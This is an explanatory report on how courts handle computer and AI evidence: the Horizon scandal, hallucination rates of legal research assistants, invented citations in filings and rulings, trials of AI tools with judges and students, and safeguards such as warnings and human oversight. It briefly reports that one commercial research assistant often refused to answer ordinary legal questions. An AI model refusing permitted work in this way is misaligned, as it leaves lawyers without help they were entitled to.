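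In principle, the threshold for overturning the presumption is low, and Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that after a successful challenge, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it is reliable. In practice, a defendant needs some evidence of a fault, and the other side usually owns the records that would reveal one.

The best-known victims of this problem are the people who ran local post offices in Britain. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, wrongly showed money missing from their branches, and the Post Office treated these shortfalls as evidence of theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, and many of those convicted went to prison. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the remaining convictions.

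Errors in the Post Office's Horizon software spread in the same way as a wrong face match, although Horizon was not AI and did not recommend that anyone go to prison. The Post Office investigated managers whose accounts showed false shortfalls, and an investigator who assumed that the software was right could read a manager's confusion or attempts to balance the books as signs of guilt. Some managers paid the supposed debt or pleaded guilty, which made the software look more reliable.

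In January 2025, the UK government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) accepts that the law must reflect the modern world. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's warning that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working.

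That concern is reasonable for a text message or a timestamp that nobody disputes, but less convincing for a face match or an accounting shortfall that may be the main reason for suspecting someone. The ministry's distinction between generated and recorded evidence would separate these two kinds in many cases, but not all, because modern cameras and phones process what they record.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law in 2026 during debates on the Victims and Courts Bill. A February amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have brought back section 69. The legal reform charity JUSTICE supported it in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), citing Horizon and the growing use of AI. In March, peers debated a different amendment, which would have removed the presumption and required court rules to give people a reasonable opportunity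 to challenge computer evidence.

The presumption was still in force at the time of the debate. The government planned to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Some peers welcomed the plan but complained that it left the presumption in place. One of them, Lord Beamish, described another case, over Capture, the software that some post offices used before Horizon. The first appeal against a Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

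According to Parallel Parliament, another peer, Baroness Kidron, asked how people could challenge a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. New procedural rules could help by requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults and test results early. But prosecutors cannot disclose a fault that nobody has discovered, and the breath-test error in New Jersey became known only after experts had read the code.

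## Legal research and drafting assistants

It took experts with access to the source code to find the fault in New Jersey's breath test, but a lawyer who doubts a generative assistant's answer can look up the cases and statutes it cites. This check takes time and exposes only some kinds of error.

### How an assistant answers a legal question

A language model writes by predicting one word, or part of a word, after another, based on patterns in its training text. If a lawyer asks about a filing deadline, it produces text that resembles a legal answer. Legal answers usually contain case names and page numbers, so the model tends to supply them whether or not a real case fits. It is more likely to get a famous case right than an obscure one, which may appear only a few times in the training text.

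*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model answering without retrieval to a student taking a closed-book exam. Retrieval-augmented generation makes the exam open-book: the software first searches a legal database, then gives the model the passages it found along with the question.

JudgeGPT, an assistant for judges in Pakistan, searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, which Mehmood and colleagues split into short passages. When a judge asks a question, the software chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their keywords match, and adds the ten best to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to those passages.

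Retrieval software may select a passage that uses the right words but comes from another state or from a decision that a later court overruled. It may also miss the most important case. Magesh and colleagues add that the model may follow a general rule that was common in its training text, even when the retrieved passage contains an exception.

### Three kinds of error

| Error | Example | Does a quick citation check catch it? |
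|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A brief cites "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Yes, a database search finds no such case |
| Real source that does not support the claim | An assistant explains the "moral wrong doctrine" from a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term | No, someone has to read the source |
| Outdated or incomplete law | An assistant applies an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022 | Only if the check covers later rulings, and it won't reveal a missing case |

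The first example comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which classifies errors in real court filings. It also describes a hybrid error, in which the case name and the reference belong to different cases. For example, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer who checks only that the reference exists would miss this. Other errors are smaller, such as a wrong page number or a changed word in a quotation.

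Research databases can warn a lawyer that a later court has overruled a case, but these warnings may not reveal an AI assistant's mistake. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* describes an answer in which Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. The cited case was real and still valid, so the lawyer would have had to read it to find the mistake.

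### Measured error rates

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial research assistants that use retrieval. In 2024, they put more than 200 legal questions to three of these products and to GPT-4, a general language model. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that retrieval cut hallucinations in its product "to nearly zero". Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, often by refusing to answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4.

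Answer length may explain part of the difference between the products, because a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024), Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's averaged 219.

These rates are out of date because both companies have since released newer assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé, which the researchers did not test. Retrieval still does not prevent every error, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals case, as an example. Lawyers have little independent evidence on current products. According to Williams, the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Vaquill, which sells a competing research tool, says that Westlaw declined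 to take part in a 2025 benchmark and that Lexis withdrew from it.

Liu and colleagues tested general chatbots more recently. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case was missing or its name didn't match, so the full error rate was probably higher.

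These rates are per citation, while Magesh and colleagues measured errors per answer, so the figures are not comparable. A low rate per citation can still mean many documents contain an error. If each citation independently had a 6.57% chance of being false, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation. At 1.23%, the chance would be about 12%.

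Chatbots also make mistakes about the content of the law. In the test of Indian contract law by John and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly answered 92% of the problems about established law, Perplexity 80% and Meta AI 72%. On the ten problems about recent changes to the law, these figures fell to 70%, 60% and 50%. John and colleagues suggest that the models favour the older rule because so many more judgments discuss it, but they could not test this explanation. The drop is also a rough estimate, since it is based on only ten problems.

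Average confidence on those ten problems stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Like the other two chatbots, Perplexity was often confident when it was wrong. It rated its confidence 9 or 10 on 9 of its 14 errors in the whole test. It searches the internet before answering, but it still invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice.

Of the 380 law students John and colleagues surveyed, 82% knew that submitting an invented case to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings. Even so, 53% said they checked AI answers only sometimes, and 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The questions covered fake citations, so the results can't show whether students would recognize a confidently worded answer based on outdated law.

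Leodex's *Stanford Study* describes a June 2026 comparison of AI answers with those of 16 law professors on 40 contract-law questions. In blind comparisons, reviewers preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'. A tool can therefore give better answers than an expert on average and still make errors that its user needs to catch.

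### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known count of invented material in court comes from legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Williams gives a total of more than 2,293.

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* covers court decisions about material invented by generative AI, usually fake citations. It includes decisions about filings by people without lawyers. It misses invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer corrected before a court ruled on the matter, so its total is a minimum. The total also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI.

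Charlotin told Scientific American in 2026 that new decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. The list then had just over 1,400 decisions, and it grew by nearly 800 in the next four or five months. That is faster than the rate he described, although some of the additions may be older decisions that he found later.

Early on, lawyers who cited invented cases often said they had not known a chatbot could make them up. Some had assumed it was a database of real cases like Westlaw, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Ignorance is harder to accept as an explanation after years of publicity, and some lawyers repeat the mistake even after a court has warned them. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited one in the next sentence.

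### How false material got into three rulings

Judges have also issued rulings that contained invented material. ABA Journal reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, and that the Georgia Court of Appeals overturned a divorce order that relied on fake cases (*Shahid v. Esaam*). The two federal judges explained what happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025.

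| Ruling | Who introduced the false material | What went wrong with the check | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, federal court | A law clerk who used Perplexity for drafting | The court issued an early draft that had skipped the usual review | The litigants |
| New Jersey, federal court | An intern who used ChatGPT for research | The court issued a draft that had skipped the usual review | The litigants |
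| Georgia, divorce case | Apparently the husband's lawyer, who prepared the order | The judge signed it without catching two fictitious cases | The wife, who raised it on appeal |

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) lists several kinds of error in the New Jersey ruling: invented quotations, misdescribed rulings, a case that apparently never existed, and statements wrongly attributed to the defendants. It credits the judge, Julien Neals, with detecting them, which conflicts with ABA Journal's account.

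The litigants were well placed to notice the errors because they had read the authorities for their own arguments, and the defendants knew what they themselves had said. A clerk reviewing the same draft would have had to look up each quotation. In Georgia, the false cases might never have come to light if the wife had accepted the order. Such errors by judges matter more than a lawyer's because, as Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told ABA Journal, "When judges do it, it becomes the law."

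### The JudgeGPT trial

The largest trial of a generative assistant in court took place in Pakistan. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts to three groups. They gave 1,197 judges the assistant, JudgeGPT, and six 90-minute classes on using it, which covered invented citations and how to check answers against their sources. Another 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 got only the general course.

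After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges who had JudgeGPT and the general course. The judges with targeted training also used a larger share of their prompts to improve or summarize text and a smaller share to ask open legal questions, which the classes had warned were especially likely to produce invented material.

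Across both groups, nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth of prompts, judges handed over more of their own role, for example by asking what the right decision was or asking the AI to write an order with little guidance. An unnoticed error in one of those answers could directly affect the outcome of a case.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median court, about 20% of judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in the first wave. The researchers estimate that this led the court to resolve 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

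This effect is surprisingly large. If all the extra cases came from the trained fifth of the judges, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases than before. The average judge decided 115 cases a month, so this would be about 36 more, yet the trained judges sent only about 22 prompts a month. The training itself, trained judges helping their colleagues, or other differences between courts may have contributed. The case data end in 2024, before the other two groups began their course, so they don't show how much of the effect came from JudgeGPT and how much from the classes.

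The researchers found no sign that handling the extra cases lowered quality. Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, which is less than 1% of the usual rate, and the drop is not significant under the strictest statistical tests. A language model compared rulings by the same judge from before and after the training, and rated the later ruling better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT.

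Neither measure would reliably reveal errors that judges had accepted from the assistant. Suppose JudgeGPT led the trained judges into an error in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and one in ten of those errors caused an extra appeal. That would add one appeal per 1,000 of their cases. In a court where trained judges make up a fifth of the bench, the overall rate would rise by 0.2 per 1,000, about the size of the change the researchers measured. Some litigants would never notice the error, and others could not afford to appeal. Reversals by a higher court would be more informative than the number of appeals, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that data to take several years.

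The text comparison could miss legal errors. The model assessed clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality, and a ruling could do well on all of these while relying on an overruled case. The model's preferences matched those of two Pakistani lawyers 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%). This suggests that the model judged the writing much as a lawyer would, but a lawyer comparing two rulings side by side may not look up their citations either. Measuring accepted errors would require checking each legal claim in a random sample of rulings against its source.

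### Law students with and without an assistant

Trials with law students can measure quality more closely, because every participant does the same task and graders don't know who used AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

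Later tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested Vincent AI, a legal assistant with retrieval, and o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) puts the productivity gains at roughly 30% to more than 100%, depending on the task. The o1-preview model deepened students' analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations.

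In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota asked whether early help from AI leaves students with a poorer understanding of the law. About 100 second- and third-year students acted as junior lawyers handling an unfamiliar problem about restrictions on personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks.

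| Task | Time limit | Who used AI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that explains the rule in five sources | 75 minutes | One group |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a second memo that applies the rule to a client's case | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

On the first task, students with AI worked faster and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that these students would then do worse without AI, but the students showed no loss of understanding on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos.

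Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explained the result in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* He believes that AI helped students understand the rule and that this understanding carried over to the second memo. As evidence, he notes that the advantage disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the first memo. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI may have done better because they had better notes. The multiple-choice test is a fairer measure of what they had learned, and its main finding was only that AI had done no harm.

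In the revision task, students with weak memos generally improved them with AI, but some with strong memos made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes accepted changes that made their wording less precise. If so, they relied too much on the AI, since they replaced their own good text with its worse text.

Chance could also explain why strong memos scored lower after students revised them with AI. Any grade is partly luck, so memos with unusually high grades would tend to score lower the second time even if nobody had changed them, and memos with low grades would tend to score higher. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the change was due to luck. The evidence that AI harms strong drafts is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps students summarize a set of sources.

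### Whether checking costs as much as the tool saves

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that AI often saves lawyers little time overall. Lawyers have a duty to the court and the client to be accurate, so the more work they give to an unreliable tool, the more they have to check. This checking may cancel out the time saved.

Whether an AI assistant saves time depends on which errors the lawyer checks for. Suppose a memo takes six hours without AI. With an assistant, the lawyer has a draft with 20 citations after 20 minutes.

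| What the lawyer checks | Time spent checking | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case exists and is still good law (2 minutes each) | 40 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Each case also supports the claim (8 more minutes each) | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| The draft also leaves out no important case (2.5 more hours) | 5 hours 50 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes | None (10 minutes lost) |

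These times are hypothetical, but they show why people can disagree about the paradox. A lawyer who only wants to avoid invented cases saves a lot of time, but one who also wants to be sure nothing is missing has to repeat the research.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the argument so far. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court to rule by default. Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 such requests a year, spending about four minutes on each. Of 188 approved cases that the researchers checked, 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and 10% should have led to a smaller one.

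The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements in each case. It recommends an answer for each requirement and links that answer to highlighted quotes or tables in the case file. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had them review real cases, some with the assistant and some without. Three annotators had already reviewed each case, which gave the researchers correct answers to compare with the students' answers.

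Students with the assistant were 26% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case. About 94% of their decisions were correct, compared with 88% for students without it. The gains were largest on requirements that meant searching many pages for a specific fact, such as the balance of a debt.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it would have avoided. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and student review raised that by only about one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. Because students caught most of the mistakes but accuracy rose so little, they must also have rejected some correct recommendations.

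In this task, AI clearly saved more time than checking took. The case file was only about 55 pages long, and the links took students to the relevant line. Students in the Minnesota trial also finished the first task faster with AI, although the researchers had told them to check its output against the sources. But those students had just five sources and weren't expected to search for others. Neither trial included the most time-consuming check in the table, a search of the wider law for missing cases.

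How a tool presents its output also affects how long it takes to check. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students review legal complaints. AI highlighting of the text made them about 30% faster with no loss of quality, but one-sentence AI summaries did not help. Students with both were slower than students with highlighting alone. Highlighting points the reader to the evidence without adding more text to read and check, as a summary does.

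Experience in practice has been less encouraging than these trials. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, written for Insurance Thought Leadership by a researcher from one of the newer trials, reports that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers. The researcher thinks newer tools are changing this. In the Colorado trial, officials saved almost no time with an assistant for drafting questions.

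Software could take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 legal excerpts, many with errors the researchers had planted. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the errors, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. A lawyer would still have to check every warning, and a clean result would not rule out an error.

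Checking may also become more work even if error rates fall. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. People may also file more documents if drafting becomes cheaper.

A lawyer who doesn't check an AI assistant's output saves time but leaves that work to the other side, the court's clerks and the judge. People without a lawyer often can't check it, because they can't afford the commercial databases they would need.

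## Warnings, human review and other safeguards

Courts and lawmakers usually allow decision aids that make mistakes, on condition that users know about the possible mistakes and check the output. This approach works only if informed users check more carefully and if careful checking reveals the errors. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mostly with students and lay people.

### Written cautions in Wisconsin

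A Wisconsin judge ruled out probation for Eric Loomis because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and risk assessment tools that rated him "extremely high risk". The scores came from COMPAS, software whose developer, then called Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the software had calculated it.

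In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must give the judge four cautions:

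- The developer has kept secret how the software weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as higher risk.
- Risk assessment tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

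The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But none of them includes an error rate or helps a judge recognize a wrong score. A judge who takes them seriously has reason to trust every score somewhat less. She also can't fix the problems they describe, since only the state or the developer could do a validation study.

The court also cited guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expected its staff to disagree with about 10% of risk assessments, but that figure doesn't help staff choose which scores to override.

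### Human oversight in the EU

The EU AI Act relies on human review for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

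*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an official with four minutes per case may know about automation bias but have no time to check anything. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* adds that current laws do not define adequate supervision. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

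The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Carragher's experiment, participants accepted about 44% of the software's errors. If two such people erred independently, both would accept about 19% of the errors. The pair would also reject about 13% of the software's correct answers, up from 7% for one person, because either of them could block a match. In practice, the second check would probably catch fewer errors, since the same lookalikes tend to fool different people. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

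These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for law enforcement, is 2 December 2027. This date also covers tools for courts, which belong to the same group. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Under the amending regulation, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless a system's design changes significantly after the duties begin to apply.

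The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page lists, as examples of high-risk court tools, software that drafts judgments and software that analyses the facts of a case and selects relevant precedents. Keyword search engines, transcription programs and programs that assign cases to judges are not high-risk. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out unaddressed factual questions is also exempt from the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't suggest answers. This gives courts an incentive to choose tools that judges use after forming their own view. The high-risk category covers tools for judges and for alternative dispute resolution, so it doesn't include a law firm's own research assistant.

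### Whether OxRec counts as AI

The Act covers only AI systems, and Dutch experts disagree about whether OxRec is one. To meet the legal definition, a system must, among other things, infer from its input how to generate output such as predictions. The justice inspectorate concluded that OxRec meets this requirement because its developers had trained it on data about Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known. The inspectorate decided that STATIC-99R was not an AI system, because people had devised its scoring rules.

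In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether OxRec counts as AI. Its developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s in which researchers choose the variables and how they combine, and the calculation only finds the weights. More complex machine learning can also discover combinations itself, for example that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court could decide that only this second kind of system is AI. But some simple spam filters also just estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call that machine learning.

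Bijlsma and colleagues also find the inspectorate's distinction between OxRec and STATIC-99R unconvincing. They warn that a broad definition could turn the Act into a law on statistics and affect ordinary formulas used in schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow definition would leave people without the Act's protection from scores that can affect their freedom. The EU's Court of Justice will eventually have to decide.

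The answer matters because the Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, which might have prompted someone to test OxRec's software. Officers reviewed every score, but human oversight alone did not expose the swapped formulas.

### Court and bar rules on generative AI

New York's court system adopted a policy on AI in court filings that took effect on 1 June 2026. Williams explains that it permits AI use and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the document carefully, and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they have done so, and the court can impose sanctions if they have not. The rule applies equally to people without a lawyer.

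A separate policy for New York's judges and court staff describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing, and requires AI training for the whole workforce. AI tools need approval from the courts' technology division, but this approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for a particular task.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much lawyers should check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The State Bar of Wisconsin notes that the association's opinions do not bind the state's lawyers, but considers this one instructive.

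New York's model rule addresses invented material more than omissions. The New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, which could reveal a missing precedent.

Williams mainly criticizes the rules for requiring evidence about error rates that lawyers don't have. The American Bar Association's allowance for earlier testing helps only those who can afford to test. Under New York's documents, legal aid programs should track their own error rates, and at least one judge has improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute.

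### What a safeguard has to change

The accuracy formula from the first section, A = r·c + (1 − r)(1 − w), can show how much a safeguard would help. As before, r is the aid's accuracy, and c and w are the shares of its right and wrong advice that the user accepts. Suppose a safeguard lowers w by x but also lowers c by y. The change in accuracy is then

Change in A = (1 − r)x − r·y

For an aid that is right 90% of the time, this is positive only if x is more than nine times y.

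The table applies this to a reviewer who accepts 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice.

| Change | r | c | w | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 90% | 95% | 60% | 895 |
| A warning makes the reviewer more suspicious of all advice | 90% | 85% | 50% | 815 |
| A check exposes half of the errors the reviewer would have accepted | 90% | 95% | 30% | 925 |
| The developer fixes half of the aid's errors | 95% | 95% | 60% | About 923 |

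The second row illustrates a common objection to warnings, that the distrust they create also leads people to reject good advice. In this example, the warning prevents 10 mistakes and causes 90. That would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice were more than nine times as bad as rejecting right advice. Someone who believes it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer might accept such a warning for recommendations to detain, but probably not for recommendations to release.

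The objection is weaker when the user can check the advice. A lawyer who distrusts a citation can look it up and keep it if it is correct, so her distrust takes time but doesn't make her work less accurate. A judge usually has no similar way to check a risk score, so if she distrusts it, she can only give it less weight. The same warning may therefore help a lawyer but not a judge, and may even make the judge's decisions worse.

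### Tests of warnings

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments on a simulated medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about 10 of them, all of the same type. Some participants saw a message about errors or accuracy beforehand. The table shows the share of the 10 samples with wrong advice that participants got wrong.

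| Experiment | Message | Wrong answers with the message | Wrong answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| First, 175 students | 80% of the recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| Second, 198 online participants | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| Third, 165 online participants | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

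Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing the AI's risk of error is better than emphasizing its accuracy. The averages support this, but the difference between the two messages in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong did better than students who read nothing about accuracy, though this difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

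The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. The third experiment also included 78 people who had no AI advice, and they got only 4% of the same samples wrong. People who had read the warning and used the faulty AI were about eight times as likely to make a mistake as those who had no AI advice.

Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the third experiment, people who had seen the warning got 15% of the problem samples wrong, compared with 24% of those who had received AI advice but no warning, and 6% of those who had never had AI advice. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI advice, which the researchers see as a sign that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly,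 so the evidence for this benefit is weak.

In the first two experiments, where the warnings worked, people who saw them did about as well as the others when the AI was right. This may be because they could check any recommendation by looking at the cells. In the second experiment, the warning improved overall accuracy by only about two percentage points, because the AI was wrong about just one sample in six.

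Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not keep people from following its wrong advice. After the first experiment, students who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong. This was closer to the true figure of 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet these students had followed the wrong advice most often.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 50 past cases to 878 American lay people with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions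 had low accuracy.

One possible reason is that participants could not tell which predictions were wrong. The advice may also have had little influence. In the researchers' earlier experiment with similar cases, people changed few of their predictions after seeing the program's advice, so a warning would have had little to correct. Judges might react differently from these participants. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that lay people in such research do not make real decisions as experts do, although their answers can still reveal general patterns. A judge who reads the same four cautions in every report may also stop noticing them.

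In a Boston University study reported by Scientific American, students used ChatGPT to summarize academic sources and do complex maths. Some first read a warning that it often summarizes sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. These students were significantly more likely to check the summaries, but not the maths. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematical ability, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough".

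This suggests that a law firm should warn its lawyers about the specific tasks on which AI makes mistakes and give them time to check its work. A general notice that AI makes mistakes may not change how a lawyer handles a task she already trusts the tool to do.

### Judging first and giving reasons

Some safeguards require people to think before they can accept an AI's advice. The simplest is to have them record their own judgment before they see the advice. In Agudo's experiments, this protected the first judgment from wrong advice but didn't clearly stop people from deferring to that advice once they saw it.

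Researchers who simulated drone warfare found the same problem in a stronger form. Scientific American reports that participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants' first answers were mostly right, but they usually reversed them when the robot disagreed. A person's first judgment is therefore more useful if someone records it and acts on disagreements with the AI, for example by sending them to a second reviewer.

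Küper's study of dermatologists, who also judged first, gives an idea of what such a rule would catch. The doctors' first answers differed from the AI's advice in 1,953 of 5,352 decisions, so the rule would have sent 36% of decisions to a second reviewer. These included 569 of the AI's 1,115 errors. The rule would have missed the other 546, nearly half, because the doctors had made the same mistake as the AI.

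Judging first can also lead to worse decisions if the aid is better than the person. When the dermatologists and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 71% of the time, but the doctors mostly kept their own answers. It is less clear whether risk assessment instruments are better than people. An older Scientific American article reports a study in which algorithms predicted rearrest better than people did. Researchers who had earlier found that untrained people did as well as COMPAS disputed the result.

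If both the person and the aid have useful information, a court could combine their judgments by a fixed rule instead of letting the person decide how to weigh them. For example, if a judge puts the risk at 40% and the aid puts it at 70%, the average is 55%. The judge could then neither ignore the aid nor simply copy it. But the rule would not detect errors. If the aid's figure were 30 points too high, the error would raise the average by 15 points.

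All of these steps take time. If staff at the Los Angeles court spent one minute recording their own view first on each of 30,000 requests for default judgments, it would add 500 hours of work a year. An extra ten minutes is easy to justify for a sentence of several years, but a bail judge with five minutes per hearing might skip the step or fill in the form after looking at the score.

Courts can also require written reasons, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did. But a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, which usually fit a range of sentences. The stated reasons may therefore reveal little about how the advice influenced the judge, as in Kennedy's sentencing experiment.

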